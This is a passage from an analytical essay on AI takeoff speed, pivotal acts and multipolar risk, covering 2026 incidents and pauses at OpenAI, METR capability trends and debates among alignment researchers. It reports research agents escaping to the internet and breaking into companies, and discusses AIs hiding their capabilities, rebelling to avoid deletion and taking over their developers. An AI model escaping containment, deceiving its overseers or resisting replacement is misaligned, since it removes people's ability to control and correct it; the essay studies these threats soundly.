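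The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter calls for the ability to slow down, not for anyone to slow down now, and that its signatories disagree among themselves. Someone who wants to stop next month and someone who expects never to need to slow down could both sign it. The number of signatures therefore shows that many insiders take the danger seriously, but not how much they would give up to avoid it. The timing also doesn't prove that the escape caused the letter, since the letter's stated concern is the automation of AI research, and a letter with over a thousand signatories usually takes more than a week to organise.

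OpenAI's pauses are better evidence, because the company gave something up to make them. On 18 August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which cited as reasons for concern the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the company's own rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI planned to secure its research environments, extend its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and do more alignment research. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026) reported that the pause was two weeks long and covered some of the company's reinforcement learning.

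About a month later, in a similar but smaller incident, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Before announcing in October that work had resumed, it tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

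By November OpenAI was describing its approach as defence in depth, which Kulveit had recommended. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company keeps models in isolated environments and has its strongest models continually test that isolation. When its own staff start using a model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. It adds protections against misuse before the public gets access. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

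This sequence partly supports the case for small measures, because OpenAI responded the way layered safety is supposed to work. It noticed the failures, stopped, and changed something specific, and the September failure was less serious than the July one. But the September failure came after the company had announced that it was securing its research environments, so the first round of repairs left a gap. The pauses lasted days or weeks, and nothing obliged OpenAI's competitors to stop at the same time. A model that breaks into another company is also easier to learn from than one that conceals its aims, which leaves nothing to investigate.

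A demonstration is also supposed to persuade people outside the company, and it did persuade some. In a September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called the models' recent behaviour a warning shot. They urged the companies to pace development together, and thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Critch had predicted this kind of response when he argued that surprising abilities would persuade influential outsiders. However, the lawmakers were hardly sceptics, since they had already passed AI safety laws.

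Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the employees' letter and then proposed more detailed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access like that of employees. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

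Amodei also gives an example of the incentives that Kulveit had in mind. When a job candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an executive describing his own strategy, but his account at least describes a way that safety practices could spread without anyone ordering it. It works for practices that attract good employees and are easy to adopt. A practice that delayed every new model by half a year would be much harder to spread this way.

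Anthropic has adopted some of the proposals voluntarily and has begun working with embedded evaluators. The rest would need Congress to act, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Between July and November, the evidence of danger led to a letter, two short pauses at one company, voluntary commitments and a draft of principles for a law. That is faster than sceptics of gradual measures might have expected, but all of it is still reversible and none of it binds a company that wants to carry on.

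### Free energy and computer security

Changes in free energy are easiest to see in computer security, because an escaped AI would probably try to take over other people's machines. Carlsmith suggested that if AI could prove enough of the world's software secure, it would be far harder for rogue AIs to steal computing power or copy themselves out of a laboratory. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported a large step in that direction. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

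Such proofs used to take a huge amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. A proof is better than a search for bugs because it covers every case within its scope, including attacks nobody has thought of. But the scope can be narrow. One of the new results concerns a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips. It shows that test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error, provided they do one thing at a time and the input is no larger than a set size. It doesn't rule out other kinds of mistake, or errors in programs that other people build with the library.

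Attackers were using AI too. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

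That last finding means defenders already know how to remove much of the free energy that these attackers exploit, but many of them haven't done it, although the advice is old and the attacks are real. Proving a library correct doesn't help a hospital that never installs the new version, or an office where somebody gives a password to a stranger on the telephone. AI may eventually do this routine work as well, but the organisations that have neglected it would have to let it.

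Partial coverage also helps less than one might expect. Suppose an attacker can reach 200 pieces of software in a company, and each independently has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that lets the attacker in. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 98%. If the company replaces half of them with software proved secure, the chance is still 87%, and it falls to 33% only when 180 of the 200 are secure. Small measures of this kind may therefore seem to achieve little for a long time and then achieve a great deal. Whether they come soon enough depends on how quickly attackers improve.

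The count of verified libraries and the rise in attacks don't show which side is winning, because few organisations have yet had time to adopt that defence and the attacks were carried out by people using AIs weaker than the best ones. An unaligned AI acting for itself could be more patient than a criminal and would not need to sell what it stole. OpenAI's two incidents are closer to that case. In July, the agents found a way into two technology companies that presumably cared about security. In September, the model got out through a configuration error, which a proof about a software library would not have prevented.

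## Why a soft takeoff might not remove the need

Some people who expect a soft takeoff still think humanity may need a pivotal act. They worry that during the extra years, AI systems might develop dangerous abilities before useful ones, and that everybody might get access to the dangerous ones.

### Whether useful AI comes before dangerous AI

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), Kulveit gives the hopeful view of gradual progress. If AI improves smoothly, there will be AIs between the harmless ones and the lethal ones. One might be slightly better than people at some science but still bad at planning to kill everyone. Another might try to deceive its developers but do it badly. Developers could test a model for deception throughout its training, and because its skill at deception would grow gradually, they could stop and study it when its scores began to rise.

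Such AIs might exist without being capable of a pivotal act. In the comments, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that even a slow takeoff has two thresholds: the level $D$ at which AI becomes dangerous and the level $P$ at which it can perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's claim that AI reaches $D$ first could be true no matter how slowly AI improves.

Suppose AI's ability rises slowly and steadily in two worlds, by one point a year. In the first, AI can end the acute risk period at 6 points and becomes dangerous at 9, so people have three years to use a safe tool. In the second, AI becomes dangerous at 6 points and can't end the acute risk period until 9, so for three years any careless developer can cause a catastrophe and no AI can help to stop them.

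If AI reaches the danger threshold first, slower progress can make things worse. If the hazard rate between the two thresholds is 0.3 per year, humanity has a 41% chance of getting through a three-year gap. If AI improves at half the pace, the gap lasts six years and the chance falls to 17%. A sudden jump from 5 points to 10 would skip the gap, but the first AI after the jump would be lethal as well as useful, and nobody would have practised on anything like it.

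This calculation treats the thresholds as fixed, but people can move them. Suppose that in the world where danger comes first, better security and monitoring raise the dangerous level by half a point a year from the start. AI then reaches that level in year 12, three years after it becomes useful, reversing the order. If AI improves by ten points a year while the dangerous level still rises by half a point a year, AI reaches that level in less than eight months, before it becomes useful. A slower takeoff therefore changes the order only if people use the extra time to move the thresholds. Carlsmith adds that different kinds of help may become available at different levels. For example, an AI might help negotiators reach an agreement before it can do good alignment research.

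Byrnes expected AI to go from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in perhaps a year or two. He thought people would mostly waste that time, because the safety problems would have no easy solutions and competition would rule out a pause. If the step took thirty years, he said, it would be "a different game". Kulveit was more hopeful about two years. He argued that developers choose whether to keep training a model once it passes the human level, and that a small disaster might have taught them to watch for that moment. AI might also become good at manipulating people before it becomes generally intelligent, he said, which could frighten people into stopping. Another reader objected that an AI might pretend to be stuck at the human level until it was much stronger.

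The order also depends on what kind of problem alignment is. Someone in a later discussion compared it to an excavation. If there is only sand, many workers of ordinary ability can clear it, and AIs that pose no great danger could do that work. If there is bedrock under the sand, more shovelling won't help, and the work may need an AI so capable that it would be dangerous to use. Researchers have made progress on many small parts of alignment, but we would expect that whether or not there is bedrock further down.

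### Whether a short lead is enough

A soft takeoff could also end with somebody taking over the world. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) distinguishes the size of an AI's advantage from how quickly the AI gains it. If an AI or its owner could gain a decisive strategic advantage slowly, safety measures that assume a rough balance of power might fail, and somebody might have to act before that balance was lost.

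The best-known argument that this could happen is forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He argued that for much of history, a thirty-year technological lead probably wouldn't have let a country conquer all its neighbours. Since the Industrial Revolution it probably would have, because technology changes so much more in that time. He inferred that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If a soft takeoff resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast, the thirty years shrinks to between three years and about four months. Companies and countries often have leads of that size today.

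The comparison is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its exact proportion. A lead in technology is worth less to an actor that can't get the materials to use it. In the example of 1939 Germany moved back to 1910, one reader expected that Germany would have far better tanks than anyone else but would run out of fuel, because the trade that supplied it in 1939 didn't exist yet.

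Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If a company has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find 100 a year, the company is three years ahead. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead.

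The argument still fails even though the necessary lead has also shrunk in years, because the leader needs as many secret ideas as before. If a thirty-year lead was decisive at the old pace, the leader needed 3,000 secret ideas. At the new pace a three-year lead is decisive, but that is still 3,000 ideas, and the company has only a tenth of them. A reader suggested measuring the necessary lead in ideas from the start, and Kokotajlo agreed that this might be better.

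Whether the company can build up 3,000 secret ideas depends on where its ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. His original argument works if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself, because the projects then behave like these cars. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if most of the acceleration came from a strong wind blowing on both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time gap becomes much shorter.

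A leader in a soft takeoff therefore has to produce a large share of the world's progress and keep it secret. Kokotajlo guessed that 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be a large enough share for a company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He reported that Christiano found such an advantage plausible for major powers but not for companies. Kokotajlo, however, was imagining a company that took over the government through lobbying, activism and some trickery rather than war with the United States. He usually imagined this happening after the company's own AIs had taken over the company.

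### Leaks, imitation and coalitions

Secrets leak, and rivals can copy products. This is Tom Davidson's main objection, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), to the idea that the leading country could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Selling a product shows competitors that it is possible and lets them take it apart. Even OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, with a graph of how the model improved when it had more time to think, made similar models much easier to build.

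Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If one country's technology advanced 100 times as fast as usual, foreign engineers would still need months to understand a new machine, which would be obsolete by the time they could build it. He also expected spying to become much harder once AIs did all the sensitive work, because there would be no employees to bribe.

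Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as invention. The two were imagining different rivals. Kokotajlo's had only human engineers, while Davidson's had good AIs of their own or could rent the leader's. They came closer to agreeing about rivals whose AI was six months behind. Davidson estimated that in *AI 2027*, a very fast scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He accepted that copying could well be too slow in that case. But a six-month lead is worth that much only when AI is improving extremely fast, so the example is weak evidence about a takeoff that lasts five or ten years.

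Coalitions are a better defence when growth is slower. Davidson's model of a self-contained economy after AGI is

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is its starting output and $k$ is a constant. A bigger economy grows faster, because it can turn more output into AIs and robots that produce still more. Suppose two blocs that don't trade with each other start with outputs of 60 and 40, and $k$ is 1/6,000. After 90 years the larger has 86% of the total, and after 99 years it has 98%. A small initial advantage becomes overwhelming without any jump in technology.

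The leader has to start with more than half of the world's output, though. The United States has about a quarter, so if all the other countries traded freely among themselves and had the same technology, they would outgrow it. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise the American share above half, as industrialisation multiplied Britain's share by eight. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. But the leader would also have to stop its companies from selling the technology abroad, which would cost them a lot of money. Its partners might also hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal countries can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

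A single company would find it even harder. Davidson imagines one that owns \$1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months before it loses its monopoly on the best AI. If its equipment doubles every month, it ends up with \$512 trillion, more than the roughly \$400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the equipment doubles once a year, as Davidson estimated it would just after AGI, catching up takes more than eight years. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible.

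A soft takeoff makes a decisive advantage less likely without ruling it out. The risk of one is greatest where research is secret and rivals are slow to cooperate. The leader would also need a way to counter other countries' nuclear weapons, which a lead in manufacturing doesn't remove. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects expert papers on whether AGI will upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power.

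### Many AIs under human control

If no one gains a decisive lead, more and more actors will be able to build dangerous AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff was more likely to end with many powerful AIs, because developers would license copies and competitors would have time to catch up. They thought this would keep something like the present balance of power for a while and make failure or betrayal by one AI matter less, but they didn't think it was clearly good overall.

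Yudkowsky assumes that ever weaker groups will be able to build such an AI, and a slow takeoff only postpones this. If each group that can build one has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the total chance that year is about 5% with five groups and 63% with a hundred. Even if each of the hundred groups were ten times as careful, the risk would be about 10% a year, which would still be fatal before long.

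Kulveit answers that an AI that is dangerous today may not be dangerous in a world with many others like it. He compares a world in which no single AI can kill everyone to one in which nobody owns everything. An economy and its richest members can grow much richer without anyone coming to own everything. The number of groups with AI of a given strength therefore matters less than whether any of them can overpower the rest.

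Seth Herd doesn't think such a balance would last, even if everyone's AI did exactly what its owner wanted. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he argues that developers will probably use alignment methods to build AGIs that follow human orders. If takeoff is fairly slow, a pivotal act will be risky or bloody, so nobody may attempt one. AGIs that can improve themselves then spread, and their owners face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off if all held back but each has a reason not to. People who meet repeatedly can often escape the dilemma by punishing anyone who cheats, but here whoever attacks first probably wins, so the others may never get a chance to punish them.

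A simple calculation shows how fear could start a war that hardly anyone wants. Let winning be worth 1 to an actor, losing 0, and a shared peace $s$. The actor thinks an attack would succeed with probability $w$, and that otherwise someone else will attack first, and win, with probability $q$. Attacking looks better if

$$w > (1-q)s$$

An actor that values peace at 0.9 and sees a 5% risk of being attacked needs to be at least 86% sure of winning before it attacks. If it sees a 50% risk, it needs to be only 45% sure. A dictator who values a shared peace at only 0.2 will attack with about a 19% chance of winning, even when nobody else seems threatening.

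Herd took this to be the greatest problem, because the worst actor is likely to strike first. Decent people would hesitate to kill millions on a guess about their rivals, while someone who cared only about ruling might quickly tell an AGI to hide, make itself smarter and build a robot army. Decent people might also put off a pivotal act until it had become much bloodier. By then they might have to stop three hundred owners, some with hidden factories and weapons, rather than three laboratories whose data centres everyone can find, and that might mean a nuclear war.

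One reader thought Herd underestimated how much a slow takeoff would change people. The reader argued that years of AI disrupting work, elections and research would shift public opinion, and that the people closest to the technology would come to understand the stakes. Herd agreed that society would pay attention, but replied that people who are paying attention still make bad decisions. Another reader noted that nuclear and biological weapons already favour the attacker, and the world has survived them. Herd answered that AGI might let one side win without being destroyed in return, and might spread much more widely than those weapons have.

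An alliance of AGI owners could change the calculation. A reader of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggested forming one and hoping that more people join it than strike out alone. If the alliance had most of the world's chips, a lone attacker would struggle to keep up. If $w$ fell to 15%, even the dictator in the example would do better to keep the peace. The alliance would have to form while there were still few enough owners to agree and watch one another. A participant in the discussion of *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI* thought a balance among a hundred AGIs would be too unstable to last, and that a balance among fewer would be much easier to reach.

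Herd's scenario is plausible but depends heavily on the first attacker having the advantage. If an attacker needed two years to build an army in secret and satellites could spot its factories within six months, the others would have time to respond.

### Whether good AIs can stop bad ones

Most hopes for a world of many AIs assume that the well-behaved majority can contain the rest. Byrnes argued that this would require people and their AIs to build a defence against hostile microscopic machines before an out-of-control AI could make any. They would also have to stop such an AI from tricking anyone into nuclear war, and protect the world against engineered plagues, attacks on power grids and the theft of military hardware. There are probably other threats that nobody has thought of.

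Suppose there are eight such threats and each defence has an independent 90% chance of being ready in time. Then the chance that all eight are ready is 43%. Byrnes conceded that humanity would probably survive a single failure, unless it was the defence against microscopic machines. If humanity can survive any single failure, its chance of survival rises to 81%. But the failures may not be independent, because a government too slow to prepare for plagues may also be too slow to protect its power grid.

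Byrnes thought defenders would face restrictions that an attacker could ignore. To protect nuclear weapons from an AI hacker, a defensive AI might need access to the computers that control them, and he didn't expect military officers to grant it. People might forbid their own AI to improve itself because they didn't fully trust it, while an escaped AI would improve itself freely. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds a legal problem. The owners of a defensive AI have to obey the law, so it might not be allowed to break into a stranger's computers to stop a hostile AI there. If it broke in anyway, the public might turn against it.

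Defenders have advantages too, since they would start with most of the world's computers, factories and money, and could work in the open. The first AIs to rebel might also be weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives reasons an AI might attack too early. The AI could overestimate its chances, or it could expect its developers to replace it within months and prefer a small chance of success to certain deletion. People would probably defeat such an AI and then take the next one more seriously.

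Protecting a country's computers and hospitals is also easier than winning a war. In a discussion of *AI 2027*, someone pointed out that an unhackable power grid would do France little good if an AI commanded huge robot forces built in the United States and China. Defences against separate threats work best while the attacker is small, so they have to keep it from growing as well as survive its first attack.

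The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy prefers the term "AI defense system" to "pivotal act." Her term leaves the system's form open, so it could be a worldwide network of monitors rather than a single strike. It also makes clear that the defenders need an aligned AI capable enough to run the system. Kosoy shares some of Christiano's dislike of talk about pivotal acts, partly because it leads to unproductive political arguments. But the new name doesn't settle whether such a system could develop piece by piece, or whether anyone could make it strong enough without first building a very dangerous AI.

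Kosoy also gives a reason not to rely on a soft takeoff staying soft. Christiano had earlier modelled progress with an equation in which ability $x$ grows faster the more there is of it:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax^2, \qquad x = \frac{1}{a(T-t)}$$

Growth stays smooth but becomes infinite at time $T$, so in practice something else limits it first. Kosoy suggests there may be two such curves. One describes AI that helps with research the way a better tool would. The other describes AI built specifically to improve itself, which starts out worse but gains faster.

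Suppose the ordinary curve has $a=1$ and explodes in year 20, and the other has $a=10$ and explodes in year 11. Both pass through an ability of 0.1 in year 10. Until then the ordinary AI is ahead, progress looks smooth and people seem to have another ten years. Afterwards the other kind is ahead, ability grows by 100% a year instead of 10%, and one year is left. Ability never jumps, but a defence system that in year 9 was on schedule for an explosion in year 20 would be far too late for one in year 11.

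Kosoy's equations show that this is possible, but not that it is likely. They also show that gradual progress so far is weaker evidence about what happens after AI takes over its own improvement.

### A hard takeoff without an AI-enabled act

Conversely, a hard takeoff would not necessarily require a pivotal act by an AI. If everyone stopped developing more powerful AI before the takeoff began, nobody would need an AI to stop it. Yudkowsky now sums up his proposal, a halt followed by human enhancement, as "back off and augment". A halt that reliably lasted long enough would count as a pivotal act by Arbital's definition, but people would carry it out rather than an AI.

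The expected speed would still affect when people had to stop. If AI took five years to go from human level to superintelligence, they could stop at human level and have years to correct a mistake. If it took five days, they would have to stop well short of human level, because they might not recognise the last safe model until it was too late. Governments would then have to act on less evidence, against companies whose products still seemed harmless.

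A hard takeoff may make a pivotal act necessary but leave no way to perform it, unless developers halt in time. Suppose aligning a sufficiently powerful AI takes at least six months of tests, and the leading developer is three weeks ahead. It can either use its AI untested or wait while a rival uses its own untested AI. If small measures give humanity a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe, an act that is 99.5% likely to end in catastrophe is worse than relying on those measures.

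A pivotal act could be necessary even if takeoff is soft, so the claim that only a hard takeoff would require one is wrong. Even if AI improves smoothly, it could become lethal before it becomes useful, and a world of many obedient AGIs could end in a war that began years after the takeoff. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that a slower takeoff makes people more likely to find another way to end the risk, provided they work on it and the danger doesn't spread faster than the remedies.

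In one researcher's account of how this might happen, researchers find a way of building AI that makes alignment take few resources compared with making the AI capable, nearly all developers adopt it, and regulators catch the few who don't. The researcher expected Yudkowsky to reply that this would be a pivotal act, achieved by "magical low-cost alignment" that nobody will have in time. A slow takeoff gives people longer to look for such a method and get everyone to use it, but it can't guarantee that one exists.

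## What is known about the speed of takeoff

Yudkowsky has argued about takeoff in public since at least 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to transform the world over decades, as industry had, while Yudkowsky thought it would take between a few hours and a few years. By 2021 Christiano had become the leading defender of gradual change, and late that year he and Yudkowsky argued about it at length.

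### The debate of 2021

Christiano reasoned from common sense that anyone who can build something remarkable this year could probably have built a slightly less remarkable version last year, and that people would have found a use for it. Computers, ships and chess programs all improved fairly smoothly, so he expected transformative AI to have useful predecessors.

Yudkowsky replied that a predecessor with most of the technology often has almost none of the effect. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, a reactor that could almost do so had no effect on the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also recounts his example of human evolution, in which the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to people each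 multiplied the number of neurons by about four, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships.

Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for making technology, so a small change could make them much better at it. By contrast, he argued, companies do train AI to be useful and should find the easy improvements early. Alexander compares the chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products for years but neglects to open a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution didn't select people for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains were general enough to build a nuclear plant, so a modest change in design can apparently add many abilities at once.

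They couldn't settle the question by historical analogy, because history has a precedent for almost any speed. Yudkowsky himself had concluded in 2013 that the available analogies contradict one another too much to be useful. Predictions are a better test, but the two men found few that they disagreed about and could check soon.

### How the predictions turned out

The best-known bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 under the contest's time limits, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), although only Google had officially entered.

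Christiano had offered Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit if this happened. Yudkowsky had given the event about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who used to trust them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. That modest shift mostly concerns how soon AI becomes powerful, and AI could become powerful early but still take off slowly. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

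The medal was also weaker evidence than it looked. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that both systems solved the same five of the six problems. Those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, Christiano might have won even if AI had been just as capable.

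Other forecasters had done worse. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces a post by the OpenAI researcher who announced the result. In it, he recalled being asked by his doctoral supervisor in 2021 to predict AI's progress by July 2025. He guessed that AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier set of problems than the IMO's, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Yudkowsky was less accurate about how AI would improve. He suspected in 2021 that nobody would reach AGI just by making systems like GPT-3 bigger. In Alexander's paraphrase, the first transformative AI would come after somebody discovered how to make machines truly intelligent, just as the Wright brothers built the first plane that flew rather than a failed plane with four times the wingspan. But the systems that won gold, and so won Yudkowsky the bet, were language models, as GPT-3 was.

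His suspicion isn't strictly refuted. Developers have also trained these models with extensive reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and perhaps that was one of the missing discoveries. If so, it didn't bring a sudden jump like the Wright brothers' plane. Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce very fast progress that year. Developers made that increase, and also did several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps.

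### How fast AI is improving

The most widely used measure of speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a ten-hour horizon still fails half of such tasks, and most jobs are less clearly defined than the tests, so it can't necessarily do a day's work unsupervised.

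*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. Greenblatt put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, so it has been shortening for years. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

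A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. If that pace continued, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a month of full-time work in about nine months, and to a year of full-time work in just under two years. *METR Time Horizons* was written earlier in 2026, when the pace was already close to tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of spending on computing. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

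The trend is more reliable than any single value. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated time horizon of 12 hours only two and a half months after its predecessor reached about five. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In January Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought that was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January prediction, if the old and new tasks are comparable.

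*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the present pace, an error that size would shift the date of any milestone by about four months. It remains possible that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time.

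More importantly, the trend may not cover the abilities that matter for takeoff. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. It found no acceleration on another measure, which recent training had not focused on. METR's November tests included work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

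Epoch AI's October 2026 test also points to a weakness in judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 fell far short of a human training method despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the method.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential data and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main conclusion was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. These findings are surprising because Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year.

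Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, the evaluators have seen evidence that the sceptics haven't. The best reading of both results may be that models already speed up people with good judgement but can't yet replace that judgement.

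### Growth and Christiano's test

None of this shows up clearly in world output, which was still growing by only a few per cent a year in 2026. Christiano's test requires output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. That is still possible if AI takes another decade to transform the economy, but much harder if it takes two or three years.

If the first one-year doubling started in January 2029, a slow takeoff would require a four-year doubling that covered 2025 to 2028 at the latest. With growth of 3% in both 2025 and 2026, output would then have to grow by 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. If the one-year doubling started in January 2030, growth would have to reach 25% a year from 2027 to 2029. So anyone who expects explosive growth before the end of the decade should probably expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even if AI has improved smoothly.

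Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that he expected economic growth to stay around 5% a year until AI killed everyone. The growth figures so far are consistent with his view, but equally consistent with a slow takeoff that has hardly begun, or with AI being less useful than its test scores suggest.

### Whether weaker AI came first

Christiano has the better record on continuity so far, because AI did change some occupations before it could do everything. In a speech published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the company's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in its first four years. He also described AIs that contribute ideas to mathematics, design viruses from scratch and operate laboratory equipment remotely. Clark has an interest in making AI sound important, but people outside Anthropic can also clearly see AI's effects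 on programming and computer security.

The people most affected have therefore had some warning. Governments and companies have also seen AI agents break into other companies, the kind of frightening but survivable event that gradualists expected. But Christiano pictured a world already in upheaval, and most people's lives have changed much less than that.

Progress can also look less continuous from outside a company than from inside. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a sudden step when its model Mythos appeared and no other change in the rate of progress. Someone who also looked at the company's internal models would see that step as part of a steady acceleration. A regulator who relied on public releases might be surprised by something employees had watched develop for months.

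Smooth progress up to now doesn't rule out a sudden change later. Yudkowsky used the example of the reactor to illustrate this, since the physicists could have measured its approach to a chain reaction in small, regular steps. The present trend would be misleading if AI had a similar threshold, perhaps when it no longer needs people to choose its experiments.

### How far ahead the leaders are

The leading companies' models are close in capability. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and trails it by three points on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The best models that anyone can download are mostly Chinese and some months behind.

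These comparisons cover only what companies have released. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it would not release anything with the mathematical ability of its gold-medal model for several months. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that companies run their AIs with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary customer has, so they can do far more even with the same model. Two companies whose released models seem equally capable may therefore be months apart in what they have internally, and nobody outside them can be sure which is ahead.

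A three-month lead isn't worth much at today's rate of AI progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the leader's AI can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's can. That would help a company win customers, but it wouldn't help the company stop a competitor by force.

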